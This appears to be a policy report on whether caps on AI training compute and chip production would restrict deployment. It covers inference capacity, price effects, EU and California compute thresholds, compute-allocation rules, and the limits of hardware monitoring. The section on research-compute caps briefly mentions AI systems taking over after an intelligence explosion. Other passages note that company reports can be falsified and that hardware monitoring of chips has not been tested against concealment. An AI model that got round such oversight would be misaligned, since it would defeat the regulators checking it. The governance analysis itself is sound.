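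However, the rate at which inference gets cheaper will probably slow eventually. Each serving technique has a limit, because chips can't run faster than their full speed and parameters need some minimum number of bits. In 2024, the venture capital firm a16z already doubted that lower precision could keep providing savings. There is also a limit to how small useful models can get. Epoch AI expects models below some size to lack strong general abilities, however well developers distil them, and finds heavily distilled models more brittle than their scores suggest. Adding a training cap to a production cap would make it harder to shrink models, because it would leave less room for overtraining.

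Some software gains also depend on new hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Part of that gain presumably came from faster memory and connections in newer machines, which owners of older chips would not get.

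At 3.2-fold a year, gains on existing chips would offset a thirtyfold increase in tokens per task in about three years. It would take under two years at the fast end of the interval and about eight at the slow end.

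## Would a limit on chip production also limit deployment?

A cap on chip production would eventually limit how many people could use the largest models, but this would take a year or more, and the cap would do much less to restrict abilities that models already have. Chips last for years, so the world's total keeps growing long after factories stop expanding, and better software lets each chip do more.

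### What the existing chips can serve

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second Nvidia's newest chips could generate. It counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which together had about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The calculation assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6, then the strongest open-weight model, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

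To answer a request, a chip first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer token by token, while those units mostly wait for memory. Good software uses the waiting time to read other users' prompts. The time for a batch of requests then depends on whichever takes longer in total, the arithmetic or the memory traffic.

For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving B users needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory traffic. The two are equal at 869 users. Adding users raises the rack's output up to that point, because they share the fixed 869 milliseconds it takes to fetch the parameters, but beyond it each additional user only slows the others down.

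In theory, a rack can generate 640,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs collected by SemiAnalysis and found that real systems reach about 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This reduces a rack's output to 400,000 tokens a second.

| Prompt length | Output of all the Blackwell chips (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
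| 25,000 tokens (an average coding agent's request) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (a long agent session) | 0.5 billion |

Prompts 16 times as long cut the output 40-fold, which is why agents strain the supply so much more than chatbots do.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, four times Google's traffic. Most of those are presumably input. If the ratio of input to output is eight to one, as in the short requests above, the world's models generate roughly 570 million tokens a second, or 3% of the Blackwell chips' capacity. But the volume of tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold.

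At those rates, demand would catch up with the capacity of the Blackwell chips in a little over three years. It would take about two years if the typical model needed four times the chip time of Kimi K2.6 per token, which is roughly what GPT-5.5's price suggests after allowing for OpenAI's profit margin. Demand would catch up even sooner because research and training also use many of the chips.

Epoch AI expects a crunch soon, mainly because of demand from programmers. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is two thirds of capacity if prompts are 25,000 tokens long, and eight times capacity if they are 128,000. The second comparison overstates the shortfall, because Epoch AI calculated the 4 billion from a daily budget of $300 per engineer, assuming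 the shorter prompts. The same money would buy fewer output tokens with longer prompts.

### The stock keeps growing under a cap

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that this stock tripled during the year, which means about 13 million were sold in 2025. If a cap held production at 13 million a year, the stock would still grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. It would then be three times as large as when the cap began. Without a cap, three more years of tripling would make it 27 times as large.

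The exact starting point hardly matters. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A cap at that year's production would allow capacity to grow by 62%, 38% and 28% in the following three years.

These figures ignore retirements. If chips last five years and production stays constant, the stock levels off at five years' output, or about 67 million H100-equivalents in this example. Even a complete halt in production would take a long time to reduce capacity, because so much of the stock is new. If factories had stopped at the end of 2025, about 89% of the capacity at that point would still be running at the end of 2028, assuming the stock had also tripled every year before that.

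Negotiators could accidentally loosen the cap by basing it on the latest quarter's production instead of the past year's. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold growth, four times the latest quarter's output is about 36% more than the total for the last four quarters. A cap at the latest quarter's pace would therefore let the stock of capacity grow by 91% in the cap's first year, compared with 67% under a cap at the past year's total. Buyers would also have a strong incentive to rush their orders before the cap began.

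A limit on chip production might hardly affect the largest developers at first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they outbid other buyers and doubled their share while the world's stock grew by 67%, their compute would grow 3.3-fold in a year, not far below OpenAI's fourfold annual growth in 2024 and 2025. The shortage would fall on everyone else, including smaller AI companies and social media companies that run recommendation systems for their feeds.

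### What the cap counts

The treaty would also need a unit for its limit, and the number of chips, though the obvious choice, would be the worst. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google received about 500,000 of its Broadcom-produced chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a combined capacity of 121,000 H100-equivalents. In the fourth quarter it received 22% more chips with 2.3 times the capacity. In Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, shipments reached about 800,000 chips and 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip had become ten times as powerful in about two and a half years, so a cap on the number of chips would have allowed new capacity to rise tenfold with no increase in chips.

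The difference compounds. The table shows the stock as a multiple of its size when the cap begins, assuming it tripled in the year before. The second row also assumes that each year's chips are 49% more powerful than the previous year's, matching the recent gain in performance per dollar.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of new chips held constant | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
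| Number of new chips held constant | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| No cap | 3 | 9 | 27 |

A cap could instead limit the number of wafers, the round slices of silicon that factories cut into chips. That would remove the incentive to make each chip bigger, since a bigger chip uses more of the wafer. But finer manufacturing processes and better designs would still get more computing out of each wafer.

Counting computing capacity closes most of these gaps, as long as the measure fits the use. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, but the speed of generating tokens depends largely on memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the same ratio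 held under a cap on H100-equivalents, agent capacity could grow nearly threefold in the first year while arithmetic grew by 67%. Agent capacity would probably grow less than that, because new machines would make up a smaller share of the stock.

Individual chips differ even more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own benchmark results, in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and one H200 ran 1.4. Nvidia had a strong incentive to tune the new system and little to tune the old one, but even a gap much smaller than this 41-fold one would far exceed the difference in arithmetic speed.

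A cap on arithmetic would therefore restrict training more than deployment, and chipmakers would respond by adding memory, which suits inference. Governments that wanted to slow training while people kept their AI services might accept this result. Governments that also wanted to limit deployment would have to count high-bandwidth memory too. That looks feasible, since memory is already the bottleneck in chip production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) forecasts chip output from memory shipments for this reason.

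### Chips that move from research to customers

A cap on training can instead increase deployment by freeing chips to serve users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its chips for research that makes models more capable and 19% to serve customers. In this example, cutting the research share to 19% raises the customers' share to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. Safety research and programs that screen for misuse get most of the rest.

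If production were capped at the same time, customers of such a company would get about 4.5 times as much compute after a year (1.67 × 2.7), more than the 3.4-fold growth Epoch AI expects with no cap. After two years they would have 6.3 times as much, compared with 11.6 times without either cap. Moving compute to customers would offset the production cap for over a year, but a company can do it only once.

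The size of this effect depends on what share of its chips the company already uses for inference. If OpenAI already used 44%, as one estimate suggests, reaching 51% would increase the number of chips it uses for inference by only about a sixth. The effect also depends on the kind of cap. Larsen and Dean limit all research on capabilities, whereas a limit on the size of single runs frees only the chips that large final runs would have used. If those runs took a tenth of the company's chips, and all of those chips went to serving customers, the customers' share would rise from 19% to 29%. But the company might well use them for experiments instead.

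### What would happen to prices

When chips are scarce, the price of using them rises until enough people stop or use less. How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If the amount people want at current prices grows D-fold and capacity grows S-fold, the price must rise by a factor of (D/S)^(1/e). If demand grows tenfold and capacity doubles, the price rises fivefold if e is 1 and 2.2-fold if e is 2.

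| Capacity after one year, with tenfold demand | Price if e = 1 | Price if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times as much (no cap) | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Twice as much | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.67 times as much (production held constant) | 6 times | 2.4 times |

Much of the price increase would happen without a cap. The cap's effect is the ratio between the rows, which doesn't depend on demand growth. Compared with no cap, holding production constant roughly doubles the price in the first year if e is 1 and raises it by 40% if e is 2. After three years, the price is 13 times what it would have been without the cap if e is 1, and 3.6 times if e is 2. These figures hold even if the tenfold estimate of demand is badly wrong, provided chips would have been scarce anyway. If there would have been spare capacity, the cap raises the price by less.

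A limit on chip production raises the price of chip time, and so the price of a token from any given model. Someone who needs the newest and largest model has to pay the full increase, because no smaller model can do the job yet. Someone content with last year's performance can switch to a smaller model that does the same work in less chip time. Better models and serving software have been cutting the chip time needed for a fixed level of performance by about 3.2-fold a year, so the cost of an older level keeps falling as long as chip rents rise by less than that. In the example with doubled capacity, this cost falls by 30% if e is 2 but rises by 56% if e is 1.

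Epoch AI expects this kind of split, in which everyday users would move to smaller models and companies would reserve the largest ones for work such as programming, where the newest capabilities justify a high price. Smaller models also explain some of the tenfold growth in tokens, since they made many uses affordable. A token from a small model takes less chip time, so demand for chips must have grown more slowly than demand for tokens.

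Deployment of existing abilities could still expand with no new chips. In the earlier example of a halt at the end of 2025, 89% of capacity would still be running three years later. If the 3.2-fold yearly gain lasted, that remaining capacity could do about 29 times as much work, at a fixed level of performance, as the full capacity could at the time of the halt. If the gain were 1.5-fold a year, the bottom of the range for that estimate, it could do about three times as much.

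### Fewer copies of a model that uses more inference

A developer that responds to a training cap by using more inference on each task can complete fewer tasks with the same chips. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it, "millions" according to an estimate by Dario Amodei that Ord cites. With 100 times as much inference per task, the chips could run only 1% as many copies. Ord notes that they could instead run the same number of copies, each 100 times slower, and do the same amount of work in a day. Amodei puts current systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies could end up slower than people.

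A limit on copies matters most when AI systems first match people at a job. Under the older pattern of spending most compute on pretraining, such a system might cost far less than a human worker from the start. Its owner could deploy it widely and spend the profits on more chips. A system that relies on heavy inference might cost more than the worker for a while. Ord suggests that during that time policymakers could see it demonstrated, and researchers could study its safety, before it changed the economy.

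Li and Bye estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If each agent needed 100 times the inference, the same chips would support hundreds of thousands to a few million.

A training cap and a production cap reinforce each other. Suppose a training cap cuts training compute tenfold, and the developer compensates with 14 to 25 times as much inference per task, as Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest. Even if customers get the 4.5 times as much compute calculated above, after a year the developer can handle only a third to a sixth as many of those tasks as it could have with the larger model when the caps began. Under a training cap alone, the developer could make up the difference by buying more chips, but under a production cap those chips would have to come from other users.

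The effect is confined to tasks that need the extra inference, and it would hardly touch someone with a single important problem.

### The market in 2026

The past year offers a rough test of the price model, because demand for AI grew quickly while chipmakers struggled to keep up. Chip rents rose by about 30% in the early months. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. It also bought costlier short-term compute when demand exceeded what its long-term contracts covered. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this spending at $5 billion in one quarter, based on Anthropic's stock market filing. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that rent chips to serve models and now find it harder to get enough of them.

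Token prices, by contrast, fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the industry is getting further from making a profit.

Token prices can fall even during a chip shortage. If chip rents rise by 30% while the chip time needed for a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold, the cost of that performance falls about 2.5-fold. The price war then reduces margins further.

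This reading also allows a better estimate of what a cap would do. If rents rose by 30% over a year in which capacity grew 3.4-fold, demand for chip time at constant rents grew about 4.4-fold (with e at 1) or 5.7-fold (with e at 2), well short of tenfold. With production held constant, rents would then have risen by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7. Both figures are below 3.2, so last year's level of performance would still have cost users less than before, while the newest models would have cost them roughly twice as much or more. The estimate depends heavily on one figure for rents from the first part of the year.

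By early December the signs had become mixed. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from The Information, describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers. McKay (2026) reports in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* that one of them was a well-known company with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue.

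That supports a different reading, in which companies ordered for a tenfold boom that turned out smaller. Phillips reports that businesses' use of AI has surged but their spending on it has slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, explains that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of the work. If this reading is right, a cap at current production would hardly limit deployment for a year or more, since the stock of chips would still grow by over 60% in the first year.

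If the elasticity e were 2, halving the price would quadruple use and double spending. The slowdown in spending after price cuts suggests that e is closer to 1, or even lower. This is weak evidence because some of the slowdown comes from customers switching to cheaper models, but a lower e would mean larger price rises once a cap started to bind.

Both readings could be partly true, because some companies may have spare chips while others have too few. A startup that rented a cluster to train a model has little use for it between runs, and a broker quoted in McKay's article expects AI companies to rent out their chips at such times. A company that serves other people's models needs chips all day. McKay also notes that there are still takers for the spare capacity, which suggests that chips are badly distributed more than oversupplied.

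Anthropic may soon provide a clearer signal of whether chips are still scarce. It rents chips from SpaceX under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can end the first agreement with 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the second from March, before most of the replacement capacity arrives. If Anthropic gave notice that early, it would be hard to argue that the leading developers were still short of chips.

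## Can a limit be written so that it covers inference?

A developer under a cap on single training runs has at least four ways to recover lost capability: more reinforcement learning, training data that models generate with heavy inference, more inference on each task, and agents that look for better training methods. Five kinds of rule would restrict some of these methods. No government uses any of these rules as a cap, though the European Union and California already use parts of them to decide which developers have extra safety duties.

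| Rule | More reinforcement learning | Generated training data | More inference per task | Agents doing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all compute that feeds a model | Covered | Covered in the EU, not mentioned in California | Not covered | Unclear in the EU, not covered in California |
| Lower threshold for heavy-inference models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not covered |
| Cap on one system's rate of inference | Unclear | Slower | Slower | Slower |
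| Minimum share of compute for customers | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Tested capability at a stated inference budget | Once the model exists | Once the model exists | Covered up to the budget | Once the model exists |

### Counting everything that goes into a model

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total. As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They also count the inference that produced any non-public training data, including data they discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to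 generate all 100 counts.

Under a cap, the EU's method of counting the compute used to generate training data would sharply limit the use of such data. A developer who keeps one generated token in a hundred uses 33 times as much compute on generation as on training, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP covering both would leave only about 3 × 10^22 for training. The MIRI draft doesn't count generation, and adopting the EU's method would close much of that gap.

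The European Commission lets developers leave out some compute when they add up a model's training compute. They don't have to count the compute used to test the model, train reward models, or generate public synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The most important exemption is for distillation. A developer who trains a small model on a larger one's answers counts the inference that produced the answers but not the training of the larger model. Someone distilling a model from GPT-6 Astra would therefore count none of the 10^27 FLOP used to train Astra. This makes sense for a law that classifies one model at a time, because model-written text is now common on the web, and counting the training behind all of it would put almost every new model over the threshold. But a cap meant to hold capabilities down would need a separate rule for distillation.

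The Commission also exempts research compute that helps a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. In 2025 that described nearly all research. Agents now run many experiments and read the results themselves, and it is unclear whether lessons learnt by an agent are also exempt. The guidelines can't settle this because they aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

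California's SB 53 has a shorter rule. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). It doesn't mention generated data. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check.

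Both laws place almost no burden on ordinary users, because a developer who crosses the threshold has to assess and report risks but can still train and sell the model. If a cap used the same count, users would go without any better models the cap prevented.

A weakness of both counts is that regulators depend on the developer's own arithmetic. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, a margin that hardly matters when training compute grows fivefold a year, since 30% is about two months of growth. The choice of method matters much more. Developers may either count operations or estimate them from chip-hours and the share of peak speed the chips reach. The Commission's worked examples assume a share of 50%, which would overstate the total for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning about 15-fold. Developers have to document their assumptions, so an inspector could at least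 find an error like this one.

### A lower line for reasoning models

Existing compute thresholds do not cover the inference that models use to answer customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says they do not cover inference at all, but that overlooks the EU's treatment of generated data. Ord suggests covering the inference used to answer customers indirectly, with two thresholds. Regulators would watch any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if its developer post-trained it for heavy inference.

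The exchange rate between training and inference gives a rough check on whether these two figures are far enough apart. A hundredfold cut in training takes about 200 times as much inference to offset at an exchange rate of 14, and about 600 times as much at 25. A model just below the lower line would therefore need at least 200 times as much inference to match one at the upper line. Nobody has shown that scores keep rising with that much inference, except on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

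Under a rule that covers models with special post-training, regulators would watch models like DeepSeek-R1. *The Inference Gap* puts R1's training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold, and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The rule would miss repeated sampling, which improves models without that post-training.

Ord himself objects that a second threshold would add complexity and blur a boundary whose main virtue is clarity. "Post-trained for heavy inference" has no natural cut-off, since a developer can train a model to reason for a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. The condition may not matter much, because every leading developer now trains its models to reason. A single threshold at 10^24 would cover nearly the same models and stay clear.

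A lower threshold would cover many more models, since between 50 and 100 had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The EU is under pressure to raise its threshold instead. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold because tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission had not committed to a change. Ordinary users would notice a lower threshold mainly if the extra duties discouraged small companies from releasing free models.

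### Limiting how fast a system may run

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for limiting inference directly, with a cap on how fast any one AI system may compute.

A cap of 10^20 FLOP a second, which is what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, would restrict almost nobody today. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would have used at most a tenth of that. A chatbot that writes 10,000 tokens a day for each of a billion users would need about a quarter, assuming its model has 100 billion active parameters. A cap of 10^18 FLOP a second could lengthen the Navier–Stokes search from 88 hours to about five weeks, but the chatbot could then serve only about 4% of its users' requests.

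If each counts as one system, any cap tight enough to slow a large team of agents would also ruin a popular chatbot. A regulator could instead cap the total compute used on each task. The chatbot's use would then count as a billion small tasks and the agents' work as a single large one, so ordinary users would never notice the limit. But inspectors would need to know what each copy of a model was working on, which is much harder to establish than how many chips it uses.

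A rate cap also limits the speed of inference rather than the total amount. In Ord's example of a small model matching a much larger one, each question takes about 10^18 FLOP, which ten H100s could finish in under two minutes, so the cap would barely slow someone with a few important questions. It would do more to stop AI systems from working much faster than the people who supervise them, which is a reasonable goal but a different one from holding capabilities down.

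### Reserving compute for customers

The AI Futures Project would encourage inference, as long as it serves outside customers. Its August 2026 proposal, one of four options from Lifland and colleagues, would devote at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to published safety research. Another option was a temporary pause, with all compute going to customers. A third would let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate AI research. The last would cap the risk a company may impose, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. They think this would be the best rule if governments could run it well, but also the easiest for a careless or malicious government to misuse. They called the proposals tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

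Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler rule in November. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to research on making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research, so a 15% cap would cut that share to less than a quarter of its current level.

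Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI) by one year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

The limit covers most of what a developer could do with spare chips. Training, experiments, data generation and the agents that help with them all draw on the same 15%. So do answers to customers if the company later trains on them. In the example, those answers take 2% of all compute, which raises the share that Larsen and Dean would count as capability research from 64% to 66%.

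Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives another reason to limit research as well as training runs. If a government only delays the runs, researchers keep finding better methods. These accumulated methods could produce a sudden jump in capability when the runs go ahead, and other countries could steal them before then.

Most of the chips taken from research would go to serving customers, who could buy as much inference per task as they wanted. If a model can reach a dangerous ability only by running for a long time, this rule would make that ability easier to buy. Governments would have to detect such abilities through the capability tests that Lifland and colleagues want them to run alongside the split.

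*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) responds to the worry that China would take the lead if the US slowed down. It argues that the American advantage comes more from having about nine times as much AI compute than from being a few months ahead in research. If American companies used 15% of their compute for research and Chinese companies used 64% of theirs, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute. That supports Parrack's case, but it depends on export controls continuing to hold, and it combines the compute of rival American companies, which would not share it.

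Other proposals vary the same idea. IFP, a Washington think tank, would move compute out of automated AI research only once that research passed a risk threshold. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would add a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a cap on single training runs as a backstop. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean rate a research cap as about as good as making companies wait before they use new models for research, or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and say they may well change their minds. Leicht (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing AI would mean in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed.

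### Why training and inference are hard to tell apart

A rule that limits one use of chips but not another works only if inspectors can tell the uses apart. Pretraining is fairly distinctive because thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange updates. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the chips spend most of their time generating attempts at tasks, much as they generate responses for customers. Generating training data is entirely inference. It becomes part of training only when the developer trains a model on the text, perhaps months later, so measuring the chips while they generate the text can't show whether it will be used for training.

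Larsen and Dean therefore rely mainly on records. For each inference job, the company would log the model, the user, the chip-hours and whether the output feeds into training. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into research and other work. Larsen and Dean concede that capability research is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases.

They also think that their basic method isn't robust enough for a real slowdown, in which companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They believe stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%. The error would be larger than the 5% that the August proposal leaves for ordinary research.

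Hardware measurements can support such records but not replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips. With cooperating operators, software that analyzes power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. It was distinguishing training from other kinds of computing, not from AI inference in particular. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to hide what they are doing.

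Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If one job in a hundred is training and the software gets 5% of each kind wrong, then out of 10,000 jobs it would flag 95 of the 100 training jobs and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only about one flagged job in six would be training.

Power meters can reveal a large data centre, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for them. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Even secure meters would count operations without showing what the operations were for.

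Ansari's later survey of 20 mechanisms for governing inference found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use, but this rating shows only that the technology exists. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the models itself. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, since a second rater who checked seven agreed on five. Monitoring inference affects ordinary users more than monitoring training does, because it can reveal what they ask.

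### Testing models at their highest setting

Regulators could avoid much of this problem by testing models instead of inspecting chips, because a test measures what a model can do, whatever mix of compute produced it. Ord suggests that thresholds could depend on tested abilities, assuming that users will have a large inference budget. The EU could do this under existing law, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whereas California would have to change SB 53. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires them to take inference compute into account.

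*The Inference Gap* makes more specific proposals. Developers would declare the longest reasoning a customer can request in one call to the model, test for dangerous capabilities at that setting, and log the full reasoning in high-risk uses so auditors could read it. The EU could add all three requirements to its code of practice as technical annexes.

However, the declared budget would have to apply to a whole task, not to a single call. *The Inference Gap* notes that an agent may call a model hundreds of times on one task. With a limit of 50,000 tokens per call, an agent that made 300 calls could use 15 million tokens, and a single-call test might badly underestimate the agent. Freely downloadable models are even harder to cover, because the developer doesn't control how long people run them. For these, *The Inference Gap* asks only that the documentation disclose the relevant settings.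 It leaves distillation to a separate rule that would require developers to disclose which models they had distilled.

Testing at high settings used to be expensive. o3's high-compute run on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cost about $456,000 in late 2024. If the cost of achieving a given result has fallen 13-fold a year since then, as Epoch AI estimates, the same run would now cost under $3,000. Developers would probably offer longer reasoning as it got cheaper, so the highest setting would keep rising and regulators would have to repeat the tests. Ordinary users would get new models later and, in high-risk uses, have less privacy.

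The strongest argument against relying on tests is that they come after training, when someone may already have stolen a dangerous model or misused it inside the company. A compute threshold can partly address this by identifying in advance which models need tests. The Commission also encourages developers to cooperate informally during training. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the AI Act even if its developer never releases it, whereas Ord had assumed that oversight begins only when a model reaches the EU market.

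Tests can also miss abilities that appear only with more inference than the testers used. Testing with several amounts of inference would help. If scores have levelled off by the largest amount, regulators can be more confident that they have seen most of what the model can do. If scores are still rising, they should treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to require developers to submit to such tests. It can also order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has only 36 staff, and the Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first.
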